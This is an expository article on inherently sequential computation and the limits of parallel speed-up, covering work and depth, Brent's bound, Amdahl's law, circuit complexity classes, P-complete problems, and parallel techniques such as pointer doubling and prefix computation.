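# Inherently sequential computation and the limits of reasoning in parallel

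## Total work and the longest chain of steps

Parallel computing splits a computation among several processors that run at the same time. Some computations split well and others hardly at all, depending on how often a step has to wait for the result of an earlier one. Computational complexity theory, the field that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, calls a problem *inherently sequential* if one machine can solve it in a reasonable time but no reasonable number of machines can solve it dramatically faster. The same question applies to people and AI systems. If a task takes one reasoner a thousand steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, can a million reasoners finish it in the time of ten steps?

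Parallel processors can finish a task in less time than one algorithm's longest chain of steps requires if another algorithm reaches the same answer through a shorter chain. For most tasks of interest, nobody knows how to prove that no such algorithm exists.

The longest chain of steps also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Because software is easy to copy, more intellects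 may well be easier to get than faster or better ones. Whether they can substitute for speed or quality depends partly on the length of the longest unavoidable chain of steps.

### Work, depth and width

For decades, long chains of steps took less and less time because each step got faster. These gains tapered off when processors reached about 3 gigahertz and ran into limits on how much heat a chip can shed, and manufacturers began to add processors instead. In *CME 323*, the notes of a Stanford course, Zadeh and Santucci (2017) give this as the reason programmers can no longer tell from a count of operations how long a program will run.

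A diagram replaces the single count. Each elementary step is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another when the later step needs the earlier one's result. The *work* of the computation, W, is the total number of dots. Its *depth*, D, is the number of dots on the longest path along the arrows. Its *width* is the number of steps running at the same time, which can change during the computation. With unlimited workers, every step starts as soon as its inputs are ready, so the whole computation takes time D, and adding workers can't reduce that time unless the diagram changes.

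Sometimes it is easy to rearrange a computation so that its longest chain of steps is shorter. The obvious program for summing 1,024 numbers adds them one by one to a running total. Each of its 1,023 additions depends on the one before, so a second processor doesn't help. Adding the numbers in pairs instead takes 512 additions in the first round, 256 in the second, and so on down to a single addition in the tenth. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth, the length of the longest chain, drops from 1,023 to 10. This works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't change the result. Zadeh and Santucci point out that the same analysis covers any associative operation on two inputs, such as taking the larger of two numbers.

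Depth is therefore primarily a property of a method. The depth of a *problem* is the depth of the shallowest method that solves it with a feasible amount of total work, and this is much harder to determine.

A cryptographic hash function can scramble a 256-bit string into another 256-bit string with no visible pattern. Applying such a function 1,000 times, first to a starting string and then each time to its previous output, has no evident shortcut, so the chain seems to stay 1,000 applications long. If the function were "add 7" instead, adding 7,000 once would give the same result.

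A general way to break a dependency is to prepare for every possible result. *Quantum precomputation* (Bene Watts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-stage task in which the first stage yields a single bit that decides which of two procedures the second stage must run. One can run both procedures alongside the first stage and keep the right output when the bit arrives. If each piece takes the same time, the wait falls by almost half and the work rises from two units to three. The method becomes impractical when the first result is much longer than a bit, since preparing for every 256-bit string would take about 10<sup>77</sup> preparations.

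If the strings are only 20 bits long, however, there are 1,048,576 of them, and each can be given to its own worker. In the first round, each worker scrambles its string. In the second, each looks up what its result turns into, which gives the outcome of two applications. Each further round doubles the number of applications, so after nine doublings the workers have a complete table for 512. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, one worker can follow the starting string through the tables for those numbers as they become ready. About a million workers thus finish a thousand dependent steps in eleven rounds, but they perform some ten million operations instead of a thousand. Whether this method is practical depends on the number of possible intermediate results, which is far too large for 256-bit strings.

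That argument addresses only one trick and doesn't prove that the large scrambling function has no other kind of shortcut. Cryptographers who want a guaranteed delay have to rely on functions with no known shortcut.

### Brent's bound

Nobody has unlimited workers, so the practical question is how long a computation takes with p of them. Two limits are immediate. The time cannot be less than W/p, because p workers perform at most p steps at once, and it cannot be less than D. Brent's theorem, from 1974, supplies the other side:

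time with p workers ≤ W/p + D

To prove the bound, we can sort the steps into D layers so that each step depends only on steps in earlier layers. With p workers, a layer of m steps takes at most m/p + 1 units of time, where the extra unit covers a last batch too small to occupy every worker. Over all layers, the m/p terms add up to W/p and the extra units to D, so the total time is at most W/p + D.

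Pollett (2015), in *More Multithreaded algorithms*, states the theorem for a greedy schedule, one in which no worker sits idle while a step is ready to run. This stronger version is useful because, as Kuhn (2019) notes in *Algorithm Theory*, whoever assigns the steps generally does not know how the computation will evolve. A greedy schedule takes at most twice as long as the best schedule planned in advance, since W/p + D is never more than twice the larger of its two terms.

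Suppose a task has W = 1,000,000 steps in all and a longest chain of D = 1,000.

| Workers | Time is at least | Time is at most (Brent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

With 100 workers, the guaranteed time depends mostly on the total work, but with a million it depends almost entirely on the longest chain. Having 10,000 times as many workers cuts the guaranteed time only about elevenfold, and on average 999 in every thousand of the million workers are idle. The chain starts to matter more than the total work at around W/D workers, here 1,000. W/D is also the largest speed-up this method allows over a single worker.

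The bound is optimistic because it assumes that all steps take equally long and that every worker can read every result instantly. People and AI systems that pass results to one another spend time writing and reading them.

### Amdahl's law

An older and cruder limit needs only one number, the fraction s of a task that has to run serially. If the rest divides perfectly among p workers, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

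and as p grows this approaches 1/s. For a task that is 5% serial, ten workers give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8, a thousand give 19.6, and no number gives more than 20. It is easy to see why: if the task takes one worker 20 hours, one of those hours is serial, and that hour remains when everything else has shrunk to nothing.

Amdahl's law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer who argued for single fast processors over many linked ones. Amdahl (1967) reported that "housekeeping", the management of data, had made up about 40% of the instructions in production computing for some ten years and appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and concluded that throughput could be at most five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale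 computing capabilities*, contains no equations. Guihai Chen, who later retyped it, notes that later readers turned its verbal argument into the formula.

The law's arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the 40% described the programs of one decade, and graphics processors with thousands of cores have since done very well on work that suits them. A standing objection to how people apply the law is that they hold the size of the task fixed. In a comment printed with the 2007 reissue of the paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that on larger problems the serial share can become negligible and large numbers of processors very efficient. If the serial part stays at one hour while the divisible part grows from 19 hours to 19,000, a thousand workers finish in 20 hours what would take one worker more than two years, a speed-up of about 950.

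Both sides are right, but about different quantities. Larger teams can do far more in a given time, but the original 20-hour task still takes at least an hour. Whether a million AI systems could produce a decade of research in a month depends on whether that means a decade's volume of results or a particular result that took a decade to reach.

### Circuits and the ladder of complexity classes

Brent's bound and Amdahl's law both apply to a given method. To study a problem across all possible methods, theorists use *circuits*, whose depth is easy to count. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The number of gates is the circuit's size, which corresponds to work, and the length of the longest path through the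 circuit is its depth.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually require that a simple rule generate the whole family, since otherwise its designer could build in answers that no computer could work out. Size is *polynomial* if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, as n grows. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a circuit is practical. Depth is *logarithmic* if it grows in proportion to log n. For a million input bits, log₂ n is about 20, and even its square is only about 400.

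Six classes of problems recur in this subject, here from the smallest to the largest.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve, when AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. However long the input, the number of layers stays the same.
- TC0 also allows threshold gates, which count their inputs and compare the count with a fixed number. A majority gate, which checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1, is the standard example.
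- NC1 allows logarithmic depth but restricts every gate to at most two inputs.
- L contains the problems that one sequential machine can solve with a working memory proportional to log n, enough for a fixed number of counters or bookmarks into the input.
- NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in time polynomial in log n with polynomially many processors. Designs of parallel machine differ in how processors share memory, but *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) notes that the differences are too small to affect which problems fall in NC.
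- P contains the problems that one machine can solve in polynomially many steps.

Each class contains the ones before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NC ⊆ P

TC0 lies inside NC1 because a shallow network of two-input gates can do the counting that a large threshold gate does. L lies inside NC by the same argument as for the 20-bit scrambler. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, so a parallel machine can assign a processor to each state and repeatedly double the number of steps traced from it. NC lies inside P because one machine can do all the processors' work in turn.

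The symbol ⊊ marks a proved difference and occurs only once, between AC0 and TC0. Majority is in TC0, and no AC0 circuit can compute it. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) gives another example, a version of a tile game in which whether a player can win depends on comparing two counts. This places the problem in TC0 and outside AC0. No one has ruled out equality at any other step on the ladder. Most theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, according to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026). The question was still open on November 10, 2026, when *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) listed what was known. The separations it cites are between classes much further apart on the ladder. For instance, NC1 differs from the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which contains all of P and may be much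 larger.

The date matters because complexity theory advanced unusually fast in 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, as Fortnow (2026) reported the next day in *Open No More*. One contains a proof that random choices add nothing to the power of L, which settles an old question about L but does not change what is known about how L relates to NC or P. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply instead of handling bits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why this result does not carry over to ordinary circuits. The counterpart for ordinary circuits would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth around (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Theorists consider this counting task far harder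 than anything in P, but the new proof does not establish the depth limit even for it.

Whether NC equals P has been an open question since 1981 and remained so in early December 2026. If the two are equal, every problem that one machine can solve in polynomial time has a fast parallel solution, so no problem in P is inherently sequential. Few theorists expect this. They consider the P-complete problems the most likely counterexamples, because a fast parallel solution to any one of them would yield one for every problem in P.

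## Problems believed to have no fast parallel solution

Nobody has yet proved that any problem in P is inherently sequential, so theorists instead prove that one problem is at least as hard to parallelise as another. The P-complete problems are at least as hard to parallelise as every other problem in P. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) catalogues these problems and argues that none of them has a fast parallel solution.

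### Reductions

A reduction turns questions of one kind into questions of another. For example, sorting a list of different numbers reduces to ranking them, which means counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each one. Once we have these counts, every number can move to its place in a single parallel step. Ranking is easy to parallelise. For 1,000 numbers, a million workers can compare all pairs at once, and adding up the results for each number takes ten more rounds. A fast parallel method for ranking therefore also gives us one for sorting.

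If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast parallel method for B would also give one for A. Complexity theorists mostly use this inference in reverse. If years of effort have produced no fast parallel method for A, they conclude that B probably has none either.

For yes-or-no problems, a reduction from A to B is a function f that converts each input x of A into an input f(x) of B with the same answer. The function f must also be in NC, meaning that a parallel machine can compute it quickly. If f could take polynomial time, it could solve any problem A in P and then write down an input of B with the right answer. Every problem in P would then reduce to checking whether a string is "1", and we could learn nothing about parallel time from reductions.

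A problem is *P-complete* if it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it in this sense. If one P-complete problem is in NC, then NC = P, because a parallel machine could quickly solve any problem in P by converting its input and running the fast method on the result. Since reductions can be chained, we can prove that another problem in P is P-complete by reducing a known P-complete problem to it. Proving the first problem P-complete is harder because the proof has to cover every problem in P.

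### Unrolling a computation into a circuit

The *circuit value problem* is to find the output of a given circuit on given input bits. It is in P because a single machine can evaluate the gates one at a time, each after the gates that feed it. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that it is P-complete.

The idea behind the proof is to draw a fresh copy of the computer's hardware for every moment of the run and connect each copy to the next. We can do this because computers consist of logic gates, and a polynomial-time run uses them only polynomially many times. The proof uses a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that can do everything an ordinary computer does with at most a polynomial slowdown. It has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that sits at one cell. At every step, the machine writes a symbol, enters a new internal state and moves the head by at most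 one cell. A fixed table of rules determines these actions from the symbol under the head and the machine's current state.

Greenlaw and colleagues give the construction in full. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. Take any problem in P and a Turing machine that solves it in at most t steps. The head starts at the left end of the tape and moves at most one cell per step, so only the first t + 1 cells matter.
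2. Draw a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each cell. In each square, record the cell's symbol at that moment, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. The grid is a complete record of the run.
3. Each square depends on only three squares in the row above: the one for the same cell and the ones for its two neighbours. Since the machine has a fixed number of symbols and states, a small circuit of fixed size can compute the square from those three.
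4. Put a copy of this small circuit in every square and connect it to the three squares above. The top row receives the input. The machine writes its answer in the first cell before it stops, so the first square of the bottom row gives the answer.

A run of 1,000 steps becomes about a million copies of the small circuit. The copies are easy to draw in parallel because they are identical and a worker can determine each one's connections from its row and column alone. The conversion is therefore a valid reduction, and a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would give one for every problem in P.

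The construction by itself saves no time. A run of t steps gives a circuit about t layers deep, so evaluating it row by row takes at least t rounds. A fast evaluator would have to find the circuit's output without going through it layer by layer.

Some kinds of circuit can be evaluated quickly in parallel. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In a circuit made only of XOR gates, the output depends only on the inputs that have an odd number of paths leading to it, and counting paths is easy to parallelise, however deep the circuit. Evaluating circuits of AND and OR gates is P-complete, even without NOT gates. A fast parallel method does exist if such a circuit is laid out flat with no wires crossing, but allowing NOT gates in the flat circuit makes the problem P-complete again.

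### Deduction from if-then rules

The P-complete problem closest to everyday reasoning is deduction from *Horn clauses*, rules of the form "if these statements all hold, then that one holds". A fact is a rule with no premises. The problem is to decide whether a particular statement follows from a given set of facts and rules.

Corporate ownership gives an example. Suppose that a company controls another if it and the companies it already controls together own more than half of the other's stock. A holding company owns 60% of company A and 60% of company B, and nothing else directly. The remaining holdings are these:

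| Company | Owners | Rule for the holding company |
|---|---|---|
| C | A 30%, B 30% | if it controls A and B, it controls C |
| D | B 30%, C 30% | if it controls B and C, it controls D |
| E | C 30%, D 30% | if it controls C and D, it controls E |
| G | D 30%, F 30% | if it controls D and F, it controls G |

The holding company controls E. It starts with control of A and B, so only the first rule applies, which gives it C. The second rule then gives it D, and the third gives it E. The fourth rule never applies because nothing gives the company control of F, so it doesn't control G. Four workers checking one rule each would still need three rounds to reach E.

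A single machine can always finish this procedure in polynomial time. Each pass through the rules either adds a new conclusion or ends the search, so m rules need at most about m passes.

If A alone owned 60% of C, the rule for C would be "if it controls A, it controls C", which has a single premise. A set of such rules is like a map of one-way streets, and a statement follows if some route leads to it from a fact. The next section describes a fast parallel method for finding a route. It works because two rules can be joined before anyone knows whether their premises hold. For example, "if A, then C" and "if C, then D" give "if A, then D". As with the tables for 20-bit strings, each round doubles the length of chain covered, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000 rules.

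Rules with two premises gain more premises when they are joined. Joining "if A and B, then C" with "if C and D, then E" gives "if A, B and D, then E", which has three premises, and further joining adds more. Among 50 statements, only 2,450 rules can lead from one statement to another, but there are about 10<sup>15</sup> sets of premises, too many for workers to prepare a joined rule for each.

That shows only that one shortcut fails. To prove that the problem is P-complete, we can reduce circuit evaluation to it. For each wire in a circuit, introduce two statements, one that the wire carries 1 and one that it carries 0. An AND gate with inputs u and v and output w becomes three rules:

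- if u is 1 and v is 1, then w is 1;
- if u is 0, then w is 0;
- if v is 0, then w is 0.

An OR gate gives the same rules as an AND gate with 0 and 1 exchanged, and a NOT gate gives two rules with one premise each. The circuit's input bits are the facts. The statement "the output is 1" follows from these facts and rules exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Separate workers can translate all the gates at the same time, so the conversion takes very little parallel time. A fast parallel method for deduction with two-premise rules would also evaluate circuits quickly and, by Ladner's construction, solve every problem in P quickly in parallel.

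The first known P-complete problem had much the same form. In 1973 Stephen Cook studied *path systems*, in which an object is admissible if it is on a starting list or if a rule derives it from two admissible objects. He wanted to know whether polynomial-time problems can be solved with very little memory. Greenlaw and colleagues report that the link to parallel computing seems to have first appeared in Leslie Goldschlager's later dissertation. Their catalogue also includes the corporate takeover question.

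Two-premise rules are hard to parallelise only when the reasoning reuses its intermediate conclusions heavily. In the example, E rests on C and D, and D also rests on B and C. If we write out the argument for E in full, justifying C each time we use it, the two starting facts appear a total of five times. If the pattern continues for fifty rules, they appear about 33 billion times, although the list of rules fits on a page. Jeffrey Ullman and Allen Van Gelder proved that rule programs are in NC if every conclusion has a written-out argument of only polynomial size. A parallel machine can then split the search for an argument into searches for much smaller pieces and run them at the same time. A long chain of deductions can therefore have a fast parallel solution, even when some steps need two premises.

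### The catalogue of P-complete problems

Greenlaw and colleagues list about 140 such problems, or closer to 500 counting variations. They include linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints), computing the largest flow through a network, and deciding whether a grammar generates any sentence. People in different fields have worked on these problems for their own reasons, and no one has found a fast parallel method for any of them.

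Some entries are about the result of a particular procedure, and the underlying task may be easier. Gaussian elimination solves simultaneous equations by removing one unknown at a time. The usual version, partial pivoting, reorders the equations at each step to keep rounding errors small. Predicting a number that arises during this procedure is P-complete, but another method solves the equations in NC. Similarly, it is P-complete to find the path a greedy algorithm would build through a network by always taking the lowest-numbered available point. If any path that cannot be extended will do, a fast randomized parallel method can find one.

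An approximate answer can also be much easier to compute in parallel than an exact one. A standard rule for packing items into bins takes the largest items first and puts each in the first bin with room. Computing the packing this rule produces is P-complete, yet for any fixed percentage, an NC method can find a packing that uses at most that percentage more bins than the best possible packing, plus a small fixed number. But Greenlaw and colleagues proved that if NC and P differ, no NC method can estimate the size of one greedily built set of network points even to within a polynomial factor.

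### Why most theorists expect NC and P to differ

If NC equalled P, there would be a general way to make any polynomial-time program run dramatically faster on many processors. Greenlaw and colleagues consider this implausible because it is so hard to work out mechanically what a program does from its text. In 1995, parallelising compilers usually made programs five to ten times faster, and in rare cases fifty times. The fast parallel algorithms that people had found often looked nothing like the good sequential algorithms for the same problem.

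The best general methods the book reports either give little speedup or need an enormous number of processors. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed how to cut a Turing machine's T steps to about √T parallel steps. Their parallel machine first builds a table of what the Turing machine would do over the next √T steps from every relevant situation, then looks up each stretch in turn. A million steps become about a thousand look-ups, but the table requires at least roughly 2<sup>1,000</sup> processors. With a polynomial number of processors, the general methods known in 1995 gave only a constant-factor speedup.

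Fast parallel methods do exist for restricted kinds of machine. Nick Pippenger, after whom NC ("Nick's Class") is named, showed that NC contains exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time by Turing machines whose heads change direction only a number of times polynomial in log n, where n is the input length. If the heads may change direction polynomially many times, the machines can solve every problem in P. NC therefore equals P only if this nearly exponential increase in changes of direction lets the machines solve no additional problems.

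Proofs also show that some natural approaches fail. Any NC method can be converted into one that needs very little memory, so if NC = P, one machine could evaluate any circuit while storing very few bits at a time. The obvious way to save memory is to discard gate values and recompute them when needed. Theorists model this as a game in which a pebble on a gate means its value is in memory, and a player may place a pebble on a gate only when all the gates feeding it have pebbles. Wolfgang Paul, Robert Tarjan and James Celoni found circuits with n gates that require a number of pebbles proportional to n/log n, far more than such a small memory could hold.

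The argument from the pebble game has become weaker. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote that essentially all known methods of circuit evaluation fit the game, though they noted that it leaves out methods that store combinations of values in one place. In 2025 Ryan Williams used such a method to evaluate circuits of n gates with roughly √n memory, well below the pebble limit. His result shows that a limit on one natural approach can be a poor guide to what other approaches can achieve, although √n is still far more memory than would be needed if NC = P.

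The case for NC ≠ P consists of failed attempts to find fast parallel methods for P-complete problems and obstacles to particular techniques. It is reasonable evidence, since many people have tried many different problems, but it is far from a proof. Theorists have not even ruled out that NC equals NP, which would also make P equal NP. The P versus NP question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

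### What P-completeness leaves open

A proof that a problem is P-complete shows that it is inherently sequential only if NC and P differ. Even then, it means only that no feasible parallel method is fast in the worst case, and many inputs may still be easy. If a regulator's ownership questions never need more than five rounds of deduction, five rounds of checking all the rules at once will answer them. Restricted versions of a problem can also be easy. Linear programming is P-complete in general, but Greenlaw and colleagues list a fast parallel method for when each constraint involves at most two variables.

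P-complete problems can also have very large parallel speed-ups, since P-completeness only rules out times polynomial in log n. For example, if a circuit has a million gates in a thousand layers of a thousand, a single worker needs a million steps, while a thousand workers can evaluate a layer at a time and finish in a thousand rounds. In general, a square circuit with T gates takes √T rounds with √T workers. For inputs of practical size, this kind of speed-up can be faster than an NC algorithm. When n is a million, √n is 1,000, but (log₂ n)<sup>4</sup> is about 158,000, and √n remains smaller until n reaches about 10<sup>13</sup>.

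In 1992 Anne Condon introduced *strict P-completeness* to study the limits of polynomial speed-ups. A problem has a polynomial speed-up if parallel workers can reduce its sequential time by a factor of at least some fixed power of n, such as √n or n<sup>0.1</sup>. A strictly P-complete problem has a known parallel running time, and improving that time by a further polynomial factor would give a polynomial speed-up for every problem in P.

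The main example is evaluating square circuits. Condon showed how to convert an ordinary program that runs for t steps into a square circuit about t layers deep and t gates wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. The circuit has about t² gates, and evaluating it layer by layer takes about t rounds, no better than running the program. A method that evaluated square circuits of n gates in n<sup>0.4</sup> rounds instead of n<sup>0.5</sup> would evaluate this circuit in (t²)<sup>0.4</sup> = t<sup>0.8</sup> rounds. A program of a million steps would then finish in about 63,000 rounds, and the same method would work for every other program.

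If some problem in P has no polynomial speed-up, √n is essentially the best possible time for square circuits. This assumption is stronger than NC ≠ P, because NC and P could differ even if every problem in P had some polynomial speed-up, perhaps from t steps to t<sup>0.9</sup>.

In 1995 Greenlaw and colleagues knew of only one other strictly P-complete problem, a form of planning under uncertainty over a fixed number of steps, where the limit is the cube root of n. For other problems, the best known method was slower than the conditional limit. One such problem is to find the group of mutually connected points in a network that a greedy algorithm would choose. The best method took about √n rounds, while Condon's argument ruled out only times below about n<sup>1/4</sup>. For an input of size one million, the fastest possible method could therefore take anywhere from about 32 to 1,000 rounds.

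## Tasks that look sequential but can be done in parallel

No one has found a fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem, but many other tasks that seem just as sequential have one. People tend to judge a task by the method they would use themselves, so if that method goes one step at a time, the task seems to require it.

### Pointer doubling

Suppose 1,025 numbered boxes form a single chain. Each box contains a note with the number of the next box, except the last, whose note gives its own number. A person who starts at the first box has to follow all 1,024 links one by one to find the last. A second person can't start halfway along, because nobody knows which box is halfway.

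Now suppose every box has a worker. In each round, every worker goes to the box their note points to and copies the number on the note there onto their own. After one round, every note points two links ahead, or to the last box if that is nearer. After two rounds it points four links ahead, and after ten rounds 1,024, so the note in the first box now gives the number of the last.

This method, *pointer doubling*, works because the workers can join links in the middle of the chain without knowing the path from the start. Together they take about 10,000 steps instead of 1,024. If each note also records how many links it spans, the workers can add these counts when they join links, and after ten rounds each knows how far their box is from the end.

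### Running totals and carries

Workers can compute an account's balance after each of 1,024 transactions in parallel, although the balances look like another chain because each is the previous one plus a transaction. Adding in pairs gives the final balance in ten rounds. To get the others, the workers add neighbouring pairs, find the running totals of the 512 pair sums by the same method, and fill in each missing balance with one more addition. This takes about 20 rounds and about 2,000 additions, twice as many as adding one at a time. Computer scientists call this a *prefix computation*, and it works for any associative operation.

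Carrying in addition is a less obvious case. The carry into each column depends on the column to its right, so changing one digit can change every digit of the sum to its left. For example, 4,738 + 5,261 is 9,999, but 4,738 + 5,264 is 10,002.

However, a column can treat a carry in only three ways, and a worker can tell which without knowing whether a carry will arrive. If the column's two digits add up to 10 or more, it always sends a carry. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does. If they add up to 9, it sends a carry only if it receives one. A pair of neighbouring columns also behaves in one of these three ways. The pair does what its left column does, unless the left column adds up to 9, in which case the pair does what its right column does.

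This rule for combining columns is associative, so a prefix computation finds the carry into every column. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers then takes about 20 rounds instead of 1,000. Circuits whose gates take any number of inputs can add numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to the right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all the possible starting columns at once. Addition is therefore in AC0, the lowest class on the ladder.

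### Machines with few states

A *finite automaton* is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to each symbol it reads. For example, a program that colours code has to track whether each character is in ordinary code, a quotation or a comment. In some languages, a hash sign starts a comment unless it is inside a quotation, and quotation marks inside a comment have no effect. The meaning of a hash sign can therefore depend on a quotation mark many pages earlier.

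A worker who starts in the middle of the file doesn't know which of the three states applies, but can work out the result for each of them. Every symbol corresponds to a small table that gives the new state for each old one, and two tables in a row combine into one:

| State before | After a quotation mark | After a hash sign | After a quotation mark, then a hash sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Quotation | Comment | Quotation |
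| Quotation | Code | Quotation | Comment |
| Comment | Comment | Comment | Comment |

The combined table still has three rows, and would have three rows even after a million symbols. Suppose 1,000 workers split a file of a million characters evenly. Each reads its 1,000 characters three times, once for each possible starting state, and ten rounds of combining tables then give the state at the end of the file. This takes about 3,000 steps instead of a million, a speed-up of about 330.

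The same method works for every finite automaton. A circuit of fixed depth can combine two tables of fixed size, so a circuit of logarithmic depth can handle the whole input. The problem is therefore in NC1. Transformers can learn shortcuts of this kind, as a later section describes.

### Finding a route

Finding out whether you can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets also seems to require exploring outward street by street. Instead, we can make a table with a row and a column for each of n places, and put a 1 wherever a street leads directly from the row's place to the column's place or the two places are the same.

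Next we *square* this table, or matrix. The new entry for places A and B is 1 if there is some place C with a 1 for A to C and a 1 for C to B. The squared table shows which places are connected by a route of at most two streets. Squaring it again covers routes of up to four streets, and ten squarings cover up to 1,024. Each squaring checks all middle places at once and combines the results in about log n layers, so the depth is of order (log n)². This is the fast parallel method for deduction from one-premise rules. The same method finds shortest routes if we add distances instead of checking for 1s and keep the smallest sum.

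The parallel method takes much more work. With 1,000 places, plain squaring involves checking a billion triples of places, while one person exploring the map follows at most about a million streets. Better ways to multiply matrices reduce the gap but don't close it. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that OpenAI found a method that takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> steps in October 2026, then proved in November that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits. Even ignoring constant factors, that is about 5.6 million steps per squaring for 1,000 places.

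### What makes a shortcut possible

In each of these cases, a step is a rule that turns any state into the next one. Two such rules always combine into one, and how they are grouped doesn't change the result, so in principle workers can combine the steps of any computation before they know its starting state. The difficulty is writing the combined rule in a form that is quick to use.

A table works when there are few possible states, as with the 20-bit strings, but each extra bit in the state doubles the size of the table. A 300-bit state, roughly 38 characters of text, needs about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This method is therefore infeasible when each step passes even one short sentence of results to the next, unless the steps have some special structure.

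A machine with exactly 300 bits of memory is still a finite automaton, so the problem it solves is in NC1. But the definition of NC1 ignores constant factors, even one of 10<sup>90</sup>, so membership in NC doesn't guarantee a usable parallel method.

A large state doesn't prevent steps from being combined in parallel if the combined rule has a short description. An account balance could be 300 bits long, and a thousand transactions would still combine into one number to add. Similarly, suppose each step checks one of 300 switches and, if it is on, flips some of the others. Any sequence of these steps combines into a 300 × 300 table of bits that shows which starting positions affect each switch's final position.

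The method fails if a step can also depend on two switches at once, as in "flip switch 20 if switches 5 and 9 are both on". No known description of the combined rule is both always short and quick to apply. The list of steps is short, but applying it takes as long as before. If the number of switches can grow with the input, the steps can simulate any circuit, so a fast general method for combining them would put every problem in P into NC.

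### Rebuilding algebraic circuits

Some parallel methods do more than regroup the original steps. An *algebraic circuit* has gates that add or multiply numbers, so its output is a polynomial in its inputs. The polynomial's *degree* is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. In 1983 Leslie Valiant, Sven Skyum, Stuart Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff proved that every algebraic circuit of polynomial size and polynomial degree, even one that is a long chain of gates, has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size with depth of order (log n)².

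The proof repeatedly halves the degree. Suppose the output has degree 1,000. After a preliminary clean-up, every addition gate adds polynomials of equal degree, so the degree changes only at multiplications. If we trace a path back from the output, always taking the factor of higher degree at a multiplication, we reach a gate whose product has degree above 500 but whose factors both have degree 500 or less. There are usually many such paths, and so many such gates. The output is a sum with one term for each of these gates. Each term is a product of three polynomials: the two multiplied at the gate, and the one by which the rest of the circuit multiplies their product.

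All three factors have degree at most 500. The new circuit computes them in the same way from polynomials of degree at most about 250, and continues halving the degree at each stage. Ten halvings reduce it from 1,000 to about 1. If the original circuit has a million gates, the sum at each stage has at most a million terms, and adding them takes about 20 layers. A chain of up to a million dependent steps therefore shrinks to a few hundred layers. But the new circuit needs a separate "rest of the circuit" polynomial for every pair of gates, about 10<sup>12</sup> in all.

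The condition on the degree is essential. Squaring a number 100 times in a row computes a polynomial of degree 2<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>30</sup>. A multiplication can at most double the degree, so every algebraic circuit for this polynomial has at least 100 layers. Ullman and Van Gelder's theorem about deduction similarly requires the written-out argument to stay polynomial in size.

One of the most useful polynomials of low degree is the *determinant*, a number computed from a square matrix that is zero exactly when some row is a combination of the others. Gaussian elimination computes it using division, which algebraic circuits don't have. Computational Complexity notes that Berkowitz found an efficient method that uses only addition and multiplication. Since the determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, it has a circuit with depth of order (log n)². L. Csanky had already found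 a fast parallel method in 1976.

### Bipartite matching

The determinant also led to a fast parallel method for *bipartite matching*, a problem that had looked sequential. Suppose there are n applicants and n jobs, and each applicant is qualified for some of the jobs. The problem is to decide whether every applicant can have a different suitable job and, if so, to find such an assignment. It is called "bipartite" because each pair has one member from each of two groups.

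The textbook method fills the jobs one at a time. If a new applicant is qualified only for a job that Ann holds, Ann may be able to move to Ben's job and Ben to a free one. Each chain of moves places one more applicant. Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) explain in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* that the next available chain depends on all the earlier choices, and there is no obvious way to predict those choices. The best known parallel version of this method takes about n<sup>2/3</sup> rounds for n applicants, or 10,000 rounds for a million.

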